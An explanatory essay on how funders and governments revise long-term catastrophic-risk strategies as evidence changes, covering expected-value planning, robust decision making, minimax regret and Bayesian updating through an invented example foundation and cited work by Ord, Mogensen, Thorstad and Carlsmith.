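# Revising long-term catastrophic-risk strategy as the evidence changes

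## What revising a long-range risk strategy involves

A long-range risk strategy divides money, people and attention among scenarios that could unfold over decades or centuries, some of them disastrous. It might, for example, spend half of a budget on preventing pandemics, a third on lowering the chance of nuclear war, and the rest on ways of feeding the survivors of either. Revising the strategy means changing that division when the evidence about the scenarios changes. Work on how to do this comes from decision theory, the economics of catastrophe, policy analysis and the writings of longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well.

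In December 2022, the United States Congress wrote part of the task of revising long-range risk strategy into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security must report on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year and every ten years after that. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years. The law also requires the Secretary to supplement federal operational plans with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe.

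The British government's National Risk Register is a planning tool that lists the most significant risks to the country. In July 2026 the government added seven risks, including cyber attacks on data and water infrastructure, and removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain had come to rely less on that gas, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). Some of the listed risks also receive funding. The same announcement included about £1 billion for a new pandemic preparedness strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres.

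Research institutes supply many of the estimates. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and gives likelihoods and consequences where its researchers thought that feasible. Private foundations pay for much of the work outside government, and a single foundation can dominate the funding of a small field. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that the MacArthur Foundation once provided about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction.

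### Why the division cannot be fixed once

Ord gave that figure in a talk in early 2024 on how the risks had changed in the roughly five years since he finished writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. He reviewed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and found important changes in all four.

Ord's climate example shows that a risk can look smaller either because people have acted to reduce it or because they have learned more about it. The damage from climate change depends on how much carbon people emit, how much warming the carbon produces, and how much harm the warming does. Many of the direst predictions assumed the highest of four standard emissions pathways, but the world is now heading for somewhere between the lowest two, partly because people acted to cut emissions. Estimates of how much warming the carbon produces have also become less alarming. When Ord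 wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) held that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, which left about a one in six chance of something higher. It has since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, because scientists learned that the climate was probably never as sensitive as the worst cases assumed.

The reason a danger fell matters to anyone thinking of moving money elsewhere. A danger that fell because people worked on it may rise again when they stop, while one that people had overestimated will stay low either way. The climate evidence is also mixed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that between 2014 and 2022 the IPCC came to expect serious impacts at lower temperatures, which could offset some of the good news about warming. The commenter advised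 some scepticism about the IPCC's chart, however.

Nuclear risk went up. Russia invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in two years, and Ord thought stockpiles would most likely grow. In the same years, the MacArthur Foundation left the field, whose funding roughly halved. Covid exposed weak institutions, but several vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years. In AI, the leading systems changed from game-playing agents to language models. Ord concluded that his book's threat scenario, which concerned agents, no longer applied directly, though he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models.

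RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) reported that global catastrophic risk had been increasing overall and would probably increase further in the coming decade. The ten-year interval in the American law looks long given changes of this size, since all the developments Ord described would fit between two consecutive reports.

### The basic terms

A scenario is a described course of events, good or bad, that a strategy must take into account. British health planners, for example, write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard, such as an epidemic. It describes the worst plausible form of the hazard, excluding extreme variations. The *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) explains that this is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. Assessors give each scenario two scores from 1 to 5, one for its likelihood within five years and one for its impact.

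A catastrophe is an event that does extreme harm on a very large scale, though humanity may recover from it. How much harm qualifies is a matter of choice. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least 5 billion people. Covid, which Ord thinks may have killed more than 25 million, falls far below that threshold.

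An existential catastrophe destroys nearly all the value that humanity's future could have had. Extinction is the obvious example. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives another, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The regime does most of the damage, long before the eruption. American law defines existential risk more narrowly, as the risk of human extinction only, so a planner who followed the statute would have to classify a permanent dictatorship as a global catastrophic risk.

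Cotton-Barratt and Ord also ask what to call a regime from which there remains a slight chance of escape. "Permanent" loss does not fit, since people might get out. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, that is, of the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, states one version of this exactly. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

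E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]),

where E[V] is the expected value on present evidence, E[V | C] is the expected value given that C happens, and α is a large fraction. Greaves leaves α vague on purpose, because the concept is vague: 90% would do, and so would 50%.

Greaves finds a difficulty in this version. If a population discovered that a dictatorship had secretly made itself permanent, the expected value of the future would collapse, so the formula would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe even though the discovery itself did no damage. Bad news about a danger is a reason to change a plan, but preventing people from learning it would save nobody. Greaves prefers a version that counts only what an event would cause, though she grants that her argument is not conclusive.

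A credence is the probability that a person or group assigns to a claim given their current evidence. In *The Precipice*, Ord's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century was 10%. He multiplied a 50% chance that AI reaches human level in that time by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, so evidence about either part would change the estimate. Greaves distinguishes a person's actual credence from the probability that the evidence supports. A bad day can make someone more pessimistic about humanity's future without any new evidence, and a strategy should not change because of such moods.

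Decision-makers face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Nuclear war is an example. Shulman and Thornley cite Martin Hellman's estimate that the annual chance of a war between the United States and Russia arising from something like the Cuban Missile Crisis is between 0.02% and 0.5%. If that rate held for a hundred years, the chance of at least one such war would be between about 2% and 39%. Experts also disagree about how to model a war's effects. Some expect smoke from burning cities to ruin harvests for years, and one estimate based on that view puts expected famine deaths at 5.5 billion. Others doubt that the atmospheric effects would be so severe.

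Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or labour spent on a problem. It usually falls as spending grows. If the first detectors for new pathogens went into the busiest airports, the hundredth would catch little that the others had missed. More money can therefore do little good even on an enormous problem, if others have already paid for everything useful.

### What gives a scenario a claim on resources

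A scenario's claim on the next unit of effort depends on its probability, on what is at stake, and on how much that unit would change the outcome. For a danger, and for small changes, the relation is a product:

gain from the next unit = probability × loss if it happens × share of the danger that the unit removes.

If a danger has a 5% probability and the next unit of money removes a hundredth of that probability, the reduction is 0.05 percentage points. The gain is that reduction multiplied by the loss the danger would cause.

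A probability can therefore change without changing the plan. Suppose new evidence doubles the danger to 10% but also shows that the known defences are half as effective. The next unit now removes one two-hundredth of 10%, which is still 0.05 percentage points, so the case for spending it on this danger has not changed.

The plan may also have to change even if the probability of a catastrophe stays the same. When a funder that provides 45% of a field's money leaves, good projects are likely to go unfunded, and the next grant will probably do more good than it would have done before. In the nuclear case the danger was also rising, so there were two reasons to spend more in the years when spending fell by half. Faster vaccines can similarly change the plan without making an outbreak less likely. They shorten the time for which people must rely on masks, air filters and other stopgaps, which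 changes how useful each of those is.

The stakes depend partly on values. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the people alive today. They reject the longtermist argument, which rests on the immense number of people who might live later, as a basis for public policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people today for tiny reductions in risk. More spending on most preventive measures is worthwhile whether or not future people are counted. The choice matters for refuges built to help civilisation recover, which do little for people now alive but might do a great deal for the long-run future. A planner who switched from one way of counting to the other would have to reconsider the refuges even with no new evidence about the dangers.

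Risks can rank differently depending on whether the ranking covers catastrophes or only existential catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%, because he thinks humanity would very probably recover. The first figure is half his estimate of AI risk, and the second is a hundredth of it. Much apparent disagreement about priorities may come from comparing figures for different events.

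Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* lists questions whose answers could change a strategy. Some are about probabilities, while others are about how good the future would be if no existential catastrophe occurred, whether the returns to work done within a given period diminish, and how neglected each problem will be later.

### The example foundation

The example foundation is an invented funder with 100 units of money to spend each year. It faces three invented dangers, each of which would be an existential catastrophe. Danger A is either "hard", with an 18% chance of striking this century, or "easy", with a 2% chance. The foundation thinks the two are equally likely, so its overall probability for A is the average of 18% and 2%, or 10%. Danger B has a probability of 5% and danger C has a probability of 1%.

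Whether one of the dangers strikes has no bearing on the others, so the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 84.6%, and the total risk is 15.4%. Adding the three probabilities would give 16%, which is too high because it counts more than once the cases in which two or more dangers would have struck. Shulman and Thornley do the same calculation with Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and get 17% for the century, compared with 18% from simple addition. Spread evenly over the century, a 17% risk is about 1.85% per decade.

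The foundation's 84.6% chance of avoiding all three dangers is an average of 77.1% if A is hard and 92.2% if A is easy. Evidence about A could therefore move the overall estimate by several points in either direction. The foundation also expects that, if humanity avoids all three, the future will be only 30% as good as it could be, though spending might raise that figure too.

To revise its plan, the foundation must first decide whether to rely on these probabilities at all or look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many scenarios. If it keeps the probabilities, it updates them as evidence arrives and works out how far the new figures should change its spending. It then considers which research into the dangers is worth funding, and whether to act at once or wait until it knows more. It writes down in advance which observations will make it change course. If the dangers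 recede, it must ask whether some of the 100 units would do more good by raising the 30%. Finally, it can compare its procedure with how governments and funders responded when the apparent danger from asteroids, nuclear war and AI changed.

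## Choosing whether to give the scenarios probabilities

A planner can give each scenario a single probability, give it a range of probabilities, or compare strategies without using probabilities. This choice affects which strategy looks best and determines how new evidence can change the plan.

### Planning on one set of probabilities

In expected-value planning, the planner estimates how much good each strategy would do in each scenario, multiplies each estimate by the scenario's probability, and adds up the results for each strategy. The planner then chooses the strategy with the highest total.

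Suppose the example foundation leaves danger C aside and is unsure about B as well as A. Danger A is still either hard (18%) or easy (2%). Danger B now has a 9% chance of striking if it is "large" and a 1% chance if it is "small", which still averages to 5%. These possibilities make four scenarios, and the foundation thinks each is 25% likely. Spending the whole budget on one danger would halve the risk from it, while spending half the budget would remove 30% of that risk. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each strategy would remove, ignoring the small chance that both dangers would have struck. All the figures are invented.

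| Strategy | 1: A hard, B small | 2: A hard, B large | 3: A easy, B small | 4: A easy, B large | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Half on each | 5.7 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| All on B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

On these numbers, the foundation should spend everything on A. Suppose new evidence then raises the probability of scenario 4 to 55% and lowers the other three to 15% each. Spending everything on A would remove 3.4 points on average, spending everything on B would remove 3.3, and dividing the money would remove 4.0. If scenario 4 rose to 85%, the foundation should spend everything on B. As long as the other three scenarios stay equally likely, dividing the money is best when the probability of scenario 4 is between about 38% and 72%. Below that range A is best, and above it B is.

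The philosopher John Broome recommends this approach for climate policy, even though he accepts that the evidence does not fix all the probabilities. He advises planners to keep expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022). *Tough enough?*, the paper that quotes him, examines the main objection, which is that a policy that is best on someone's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out.

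### Planning on a range of probabilities

Some evidence seems too thin to support an exact probability. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers would give the probability that the next object is toothpaste as a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga, however, thinks credences should be precise. DiGiovanni argues in a forum comment that a single number is more arbitrary than a range, because choosing a single number means favouring some ways of weighing the evidence over others for little or no reason.

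Philosophers call a credence of this kind imprecise. They represent it as a set of probability functions, each of which gives every claim in question an exact probability. The probabilities differ from one function to another. If the same strategy is best under every function, these differences do not affect the choice. Otherwise, the planner needs a rule for choosing among the strategies.

Suppose the foundation can say only that scenario 4 has a probability between 30% and 80%, with the rest divided equally among the other three. Spending everything on A is best in part of this range, dividing the money is best in another part, and spending everything on B is best in another. Under a rule that philosophers call Liberal, a strategy is permissible if it is best on at least one probability function in this range, so the foundation could choose any of the three. Under the Conservative rule,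 a strategy must be best on all of them, so none qualifies. A third rule, MaxMinEU, selects the strategy whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. The lowest value is about 2.1 points for A, 2.6 for B and 3.6 for dividing the money, so the foundation would divide it.

Mogensen and Thorstad think all these rules give too much power to a few members of the committee. Under Liberal, one member can make a strategy permissible however badly the others rate it, and under Conservative, one member can veto a strategy. MaxMinEU counts only the most pessimistic member's rating of each strategy, so it would rank two strategies equally if their lowest ratings were the same, even if one did much better on moderate assumptions.

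### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 for decisions under deep uncertainty. Analysts using RDM start with the strategies and look for the conditions in which each would fail, whereas an expected-value analysis normally starts by settling the probabilities.

The analysts and decision-makers first agree on their goals, a list of candidate strategies, and the quantities they are unsure about. The analysts then run every strategy through a computer model many times, each time with a different combination of assumptions. They use a search algorithm to find what the failures have in common. For the foundation, it would find that spending everything on A does badly when A is easy and B is large. The analysts then modify the strategy, perhaps by keeping some money back for B, and test the new version under the same combinations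 of assumptions. They show the decision-makers how much each strategy gives up under some assumptions to do better under others. A modified strategy is often adaptive, meaning that it includes rules for changing course later.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application, in which David Robalino and Lempert studied whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They compared a tax, a subsidy, and a combination of the two. They simulated people and firms choosing energy technologies, using 1,611 combinations of assumptions consistent with the available data and theory. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technologies became much cheaper with wider use or people learned about them by adopting them. Finally, they searched the wider set of possible assumptions for futures in which this conclusion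 would fail.

RDM studies often measure performance by regret. The regret of a strategy in a scenario is the difference between its result and the best result that any listed strategy achieves there:

regret = best available result in the scenario − result of the chosen strategy.

| Strategy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
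| Half on each | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| All on B | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 8.5 |

A planner who follows the minimax regret rule picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that means dividing the money, although A had the highest expected value. The calculation uses no probabilities, so the foundation would still divide its money if the probability of scenario 4 rose from 25% to 55% or 85%.

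*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, which picks the strategy with the best worst result. In the foundation's case, the two rules pick different strategies. The worst result is 1.0 points for spending everything on A, 0.9 for dividing the money and 0.5 for B, so maximin favours A. It ranks A above dividing the money because of a 0.1-point difference in scenario 3, where both dangers are small and the foundation can do little good anyway.

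### Is "good enough" a sound standard?

RDM researchers usually look for a strategy that performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, a standard known as robust satisficing, rather than insisting on the smallest possible regret. If the foundation considers removing 3 percentage points of risk good enough, dividing the money succeeds in three scenarios and each of the other strategies succeeds in two.

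Planners can apply the same standard to a set of probability functions. Spending everything on A has an expected value of at least 3 points if scenario 4's probability is below about 62%, and spending everything on B reaches 3 points if that probability is above about 44%. Dividing the money reaches 3 points throughout the foundation's range of 30% to 80%. Mogensen and Thorstad find this way of deciding attractive because it takes account of the whole committee, including its moderate members.

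They also point out that to say a strategy is good enough on "more" of the range, a planner must decide how much each part of the range counts. If the foundation counts every value between 30% and 80% equally, and treats these weights as probabilities, it can average the values to get 55%. That gives it a single probability for scenario 4, even though it adopted a range because it thought no single number was justified.

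Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, which is that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one probability function in the set were correct. Some philosophers hold that the correct response to vague evidence is the whole set, and that no single function in it is correct. But RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct function they have not found. The reply also fails when planners count scenarios instead of probability functions, because exactly one scenario will come true. Planners who count success in three scenarios out of four as better than success in two are in effect treating the scenarios as equally likely.

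The minimax regret rule avoids this difficulty because it does not count scenarios. However, its result depends heavily on which scenarios and strategies are on the list.

In the 1960s, the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed choosing the strategy that is best on most of the range, rather than one that is only good enough on most of it. Herbert Simon's case for satisficing does not explain why RDM users should settle for good enough. Simon was concerned with people who examine options one at a time and need to know when to stop, while RDM users can compare their candidate strategies side by side.

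Mogensen and Thorstad look for an answer in voting theory. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each probability function counts as one vote for the strategy it ranks highest. If 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combination wins. But if someone then offers two versions of the combination, with different subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone will win. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would probably vote for the other as well. This difference matters for policy because planners can divide almost any strategy into as many versions as they like.

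The same argument leads Mogensen and Thorstad to reject regret as the measure of what is good enough. Suppose the foundation learns of a risky project that would remove 10 points of risk in scenario 1 and none in the others. The foundation would be foolish to choose it, because its expected value at the original probabilities is only 2.5 points. But adding it to the list of options raises the largest regret of dividing the money to 4.3 points, while the largest regret of spending everything on A stays at 3.5. The minimax regret rule now favours A because of an option that nobody should take. A fixed threshold of 3 points still favours dividing the money.

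Mogensen and Thorstad add that a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better than a measure of regret does. If runaway warming were about to make the planet uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, no available policy would carry any regret, yet the event would still be a catastrophe. Planners must still choose the threshold carefully. If the foundation required 6 points, spending everything on A would succeed in two scenarios, while dividing the money would succeed in only one.

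The argument from voting theory is also incomplete. Mogensen and Thorstad show that approval voting has an advantage over voting for a single favourite, but they acknowledge that other voting methods might be better than either. Nobody has yet observed the long-run results of policies chosen with RDM, so we cannot settle the matter from experience.

### Applications in 2026

The choice between averaging and robustness makes a large difference in climate policy. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components. They found the best path for emissions cuts under each model, then tested each path in every model. The path with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When they gave every model the same probability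 and maximised expected welfare, the date was nearly thirty years later.

The reason is that cutting too little can lead to far more regret than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount produced about four times the average regret, and about fifteen times the maximum regret, of emitting 500 billion tonnes less. The worst cases came mainly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. The recommendation for 2050 therefore depends heavily on including those models. An expected-value planner who thought them likely would also favour faster cuts than the equal-weight average suggests.

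In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied principles from RDM to AI catastrophes. They argued against planning around the most likely scenario, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. Influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The researchers wrote scenarios in four classes (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks) and judged which government capabilities would help in each scenario, without giving the scenarios probabilities.

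The ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every decision rule the researchers tried. If that result holds up, governments could begin work on both before agreeing on which AI scenario is most likely. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers made the judgements themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. Under a rule that counted only decisive interventions, the ability to mobilise institutions ranked much lower.

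This tested RDM's principles without running thousands of computer simulations. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes such simulations and says its author knows of nobody using them in AI governance.

### When should a plan without probabilities change?

A foundation that uses the minimax regret rule would divide its money whether scenario 4 had a probability of 25% or 85%, even though at 85% spending everything on B would remove 4.1 points on average instead of 3.5. The rule protects the foundation against being wrong about the probabilities, but it also ignores good evidence about them, which is a serious drawback in a strategy that people intend to revise for decades.

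The foundation could reply that it would update its list of scenarios. If evidence ruled out scenario 4, for example, spending everything on A would have no regret in any of the remaining three, and the rule would recommend it. But evidence about the distant future rarely rules anything out, so the foundation would have to judge when a scenario had become too improbable to keep. RDM users make the same kind of probability judgement at the start, when they choose which futures count as "plausible".

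The choice of scenarios can also influence the result in ways that are hard to see. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. They acknowledge that leaving out weights is "a stance and not neutrality", because the mix of scenarios then acts as an implicit weighting. They also say that their method does not specify when a government should act. In a forum discussion, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of these methods accepts that the selection of scenarios can be arbitrary, but argues that researchers have developed ways to make it less arbitrary.

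Lempert argues for doing without predictions partly because of how people reach agreement. In *Decision making under deep uncertainty and the great acceleration* (2025), he says that when the future is complex and deeply uncertain, methods based on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. People who disagree about whether A is hard may still agree to divide the money. But they will find it harder to agree on when to stop dividing it if nobody has stated the probabilities the agreement depends on.

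Planners can still use probabilities at some stages of RDM. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions. They found that the combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. The foundation can use its figures of 38% and 72% in the same way. It can postpone the argument over the exact probability of scenario 4 and ask only whether the evidence puts that probability above or below each figure.

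### Probabilities with little evidence behind them

Expected-value planners can make the opposite mistake and base the plan on a probability that has hardly any support. David Thorstad, co-author of *Tough enough?*, discusses an example from the debate over longtermism. Some longtermists believe we live in a "time of perils", when existential risk is high but will fall steeply within a few centuries and then remain very low. If they are right, humanity can expect an immensely long future if it survives the present danger. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that this hypothesis matters even if it is improbable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes extremely high in expectation.

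Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects that a claim does not earn a 1% probability merely because someone has proposed it. Anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, such as that a dictator called Carol will one day torture every living being for a very long time. Such hypotheses conflict with one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis also combines several bold claims, including that risk per century will fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad thinks that such a combination should start with a very low probability, and that its defenders must argue for raising it.

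He adds that a plan becomes far less likely to succeed with each small probability it relies on. If a plan needs three independent claims to be true, and each has a 1% chance, its chance of success is one in a million.

Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He thinks Thorstad's earlier work treated the hypothesis as though showing it to be "inconclusive" were enough to set it aside. He also finds the time of perils far more credible than an invented dystopia. He is right that an unproven hypothesis can dominate an expected-value calculation, and Thorstad is right that this does not establish what probability to use. They still disagree about how plausible the time of perils is to begin with, and a planner needs arguments about the future itself to judge that.

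Giving up probabilities would not solve Thorstad's problem. A planner who included the dictator Carol in a list of scenarios and applied the minimax regret rule would give her as much influence on the plan as a scenario with strong evidence behind it. An expected-value planner could at least give her a probability close to zero.

### Conditions that favour each approach

A single set of probabilities works well when there is good evidence for them, and Lempert and his colleagues themselves recommend optimising when risks are well defined. It can also work when the evidence is weaker, if no reasonable change to the probabilities would change the choice. For example, the foundation does not need to decide whether scenario 4 has a probability of 20% or 30%, because A is the better choice at either figure.

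A range is more useful when the evidence narrows a probability without fixing it. The planner should then check whether the best strategy changes within the range. If the foundation believed that scenario 4 was between 45% and 65% likely, dividing the money would be best throughout the range, and the foundation would not need any of the rules for resolving disagreement. It would need one if the range were 30% to 80%, because the best strategy would change within that range.

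The case for leaving probabilities out is strongest when the people who must act together cannot agree on them and a robust strategy gives up little expected benefit. If all four scenarios are equally likely, the robust strategy of dividing the foundation's money would remove an expected 4.5 points of risk instead of 5.0, a tenth less. That loss may be acceptable if it makes agreement possible. If the robust strategy removed only 2 points, the foundation would have good reason to keep working on the probabilities.

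## Updating the probabilities when evidence arrives

A foundation that works with probabilities has to revise them as it learns more. The standard method is Bayes' rule, and economists and philosophers call someone who follows it a Bayesian.

### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probabilities of two claims. The example foundation thinks danger A is as likely to be hard as easy, so its odds of hard to easy are 1:1. If it thought A was 80% likely to be hard, the odds would be 4:1. When evidence arrives,

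new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is hard ÷ probability of the evidence if A is easy).

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the foundation pays for a study of A that will bring either good news or bad news. Good news has an 80% chance if A is easy and a 20% chance if A is hard. Because good news is four times as likely if A is easy, receiving it lowers the odds of hard to easy from 1:1 to 1:4. The chance that A is hard is then 20%, and the foundation's probability for the danger from A becomes 0.20 × 18% + 0.80 × 2%, or 5.2%. The total risk from all three dangers falls from 15.4% to 10.8%. Bad news would have raised the probability for A to 14.8% and the total risk to 19.9%.

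How far the odds should move depends only on how many times more likely the evidence is in one world than in the other. A frightening accident that was equally likely in both should leave the odds at 1:1, however much attention it gets. A second study with the same result would lower the odds to 1:16 and the probability of A to 2.9%, but only if its errors were independent of the first study's. If both studies relied on the same data, the second would add little.

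Before the study, the foundation thinks good and bad news are equally likely, so the probability it expects to have afterward is the average of 5.2% and 14.8%. That average is 10%, the probability it already has. The expected probability after any study should equal the current one, because if the foundation expected its probability to rise on average, it would already have a reason to raise it.

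The foundation can sometimes predict which way its estimate will probably move, however. Suppose a warning sign appears 40% of the time if A is hard and never if A is easy. The sign has a 20% chance of appearing, which would raise the estimate for A from 10% to 18%, and an 80% chance of not appearing, which would lower it to 8%. The estimate will probably fall slightly, but its expected value is still 10%, because the possible increase is four times as large as the possible decrease and a quarter as likely.

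### Predictable updating about AI risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI each time a better system came out, even if they had expected it. Writing when GPT-4 was new, he described the same pattern in himself. He had accepted for years that language models would improve quickly, but he was still surprised when he used one. He distinguished people's considered beliefs from their gut reactions, which may lag behind.

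One of his examples is an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town. Seeing a picture of the town made him feel more inclined to believe that he himself lives in a simulation. But he had agreed with a friend months earlier that people would soon build such things, so he learned almost nothing new from the picture.

Carlsmith gives a numerical example of how a slow gut reaction can distort a probability. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a future model, which he calls GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They expect to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall probability is 18%. But when the model arrives, they find it so alarming that they put the chance at 50%. If they had foreseen this reaction and thought it justified, their original probability would have been 42%.

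They could also lose money. At 20%, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe is worth $20 to them, so they would agree now to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart. But by the time they had to sell it, they would think it was worth $50.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in a 2021 report, which put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. The report also gave a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then, implying only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did. When he imagined facing such systems, he realised he would be more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

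The averaging rule also limits how often a probability can rise steeply. A Bayesian should never think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for a claim will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will become ten times as large. If someone at 1% thought they had a 30% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would add 3 percentage points to the average, which is more than the 1% they started with.

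Growing more worried over time can be reasonable. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8%. They will probably find no sign at the mile mark, which would raise the chance to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe may similarly expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches. But a passenger whose estimate jumped from 8% to 50% on finding no sign would have made a mistake.

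Deciding whether to trust the gut reaction takes judgement. A person with a phobia of flying knows they will feel in greater danger once on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate of the chance of a crash in advance. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then. A critic could reply that a vivid demonstration may cause an overreaction, just as boarding a plane does for someone with a phobia. A forecaster can settle this by writing down, before the demonstration, which observations would be more likely if the danger were real.

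Carlsmith also warns against defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Sometimes the old estimate was wrong. If strong evidence suggested that danger A had a 40% chance of striking, the foundation could not reach that figure by shifting probability between "hard" and "easy", because even "hard" gives only 18%. It would have to admit that its list of possibilities was incomplete and draw up a new one.

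### A test for overreaction

It is often hard to judge whether a forecaster has changed their mind too much, because nobody knows exactly how strong the evidence was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that uses only the forecaster's successive probabilities for a question with two possible answers.

They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. This is largest at 50% and falls to zero when the answer is certain. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Once people learn the answer, no uncertainty remains, so from the first forecast until then

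expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p),

where p is the first probability.

The foundation's study of danger A follows this rule. The probability moves by 4.8 percentage points whether the news is good or bad, and 0.048² is about 0.0023. Uncertainty starts at 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. It falls to about 0.049 after good news and rises to about 0.126 after bad news. The average of these two values is about 0.0877, which is 0.0023 below the starting value.

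For a forecaster who starts at 10%, the expected movement (the sum of the squared changes in probability) over the whole life of the question is 0.09. A single change from 10% to 40% produces that much movement, since 0.3² is 0.09. If the forecaster then returns to 10%, the total is twice the expected amount while the question is still open.

This does not show that the forecaster is irrational, because 0.09 is only an average. Suppose no evidence arrives until the last day. One time in ten the danger strikes and the probability jumps from 10% to 100%, a movement of 0.81. The other nine times the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.01. The average is 0.09, but a rational forecaster's movement will sometimes be nine times that.

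Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, would be suspicious in a single series of forecasts. For a forecaster who starts at 10%, total movement above 1.64 should occur less than 5% of the time. Exceeding that would take 19 swings between 10% and 40%. They believe the true limits are lower than the ones they can prove, but one or two large changes would still not be suspicious.

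Too little movement is even harder to detect. If a disaster could happen on any day and doesn't, a rational forecaster's probability may fall in thousands of tiny steps, whose squares add up to almost zero. A forecaster who ignored all the evidence until the end could look much the same by this measure.

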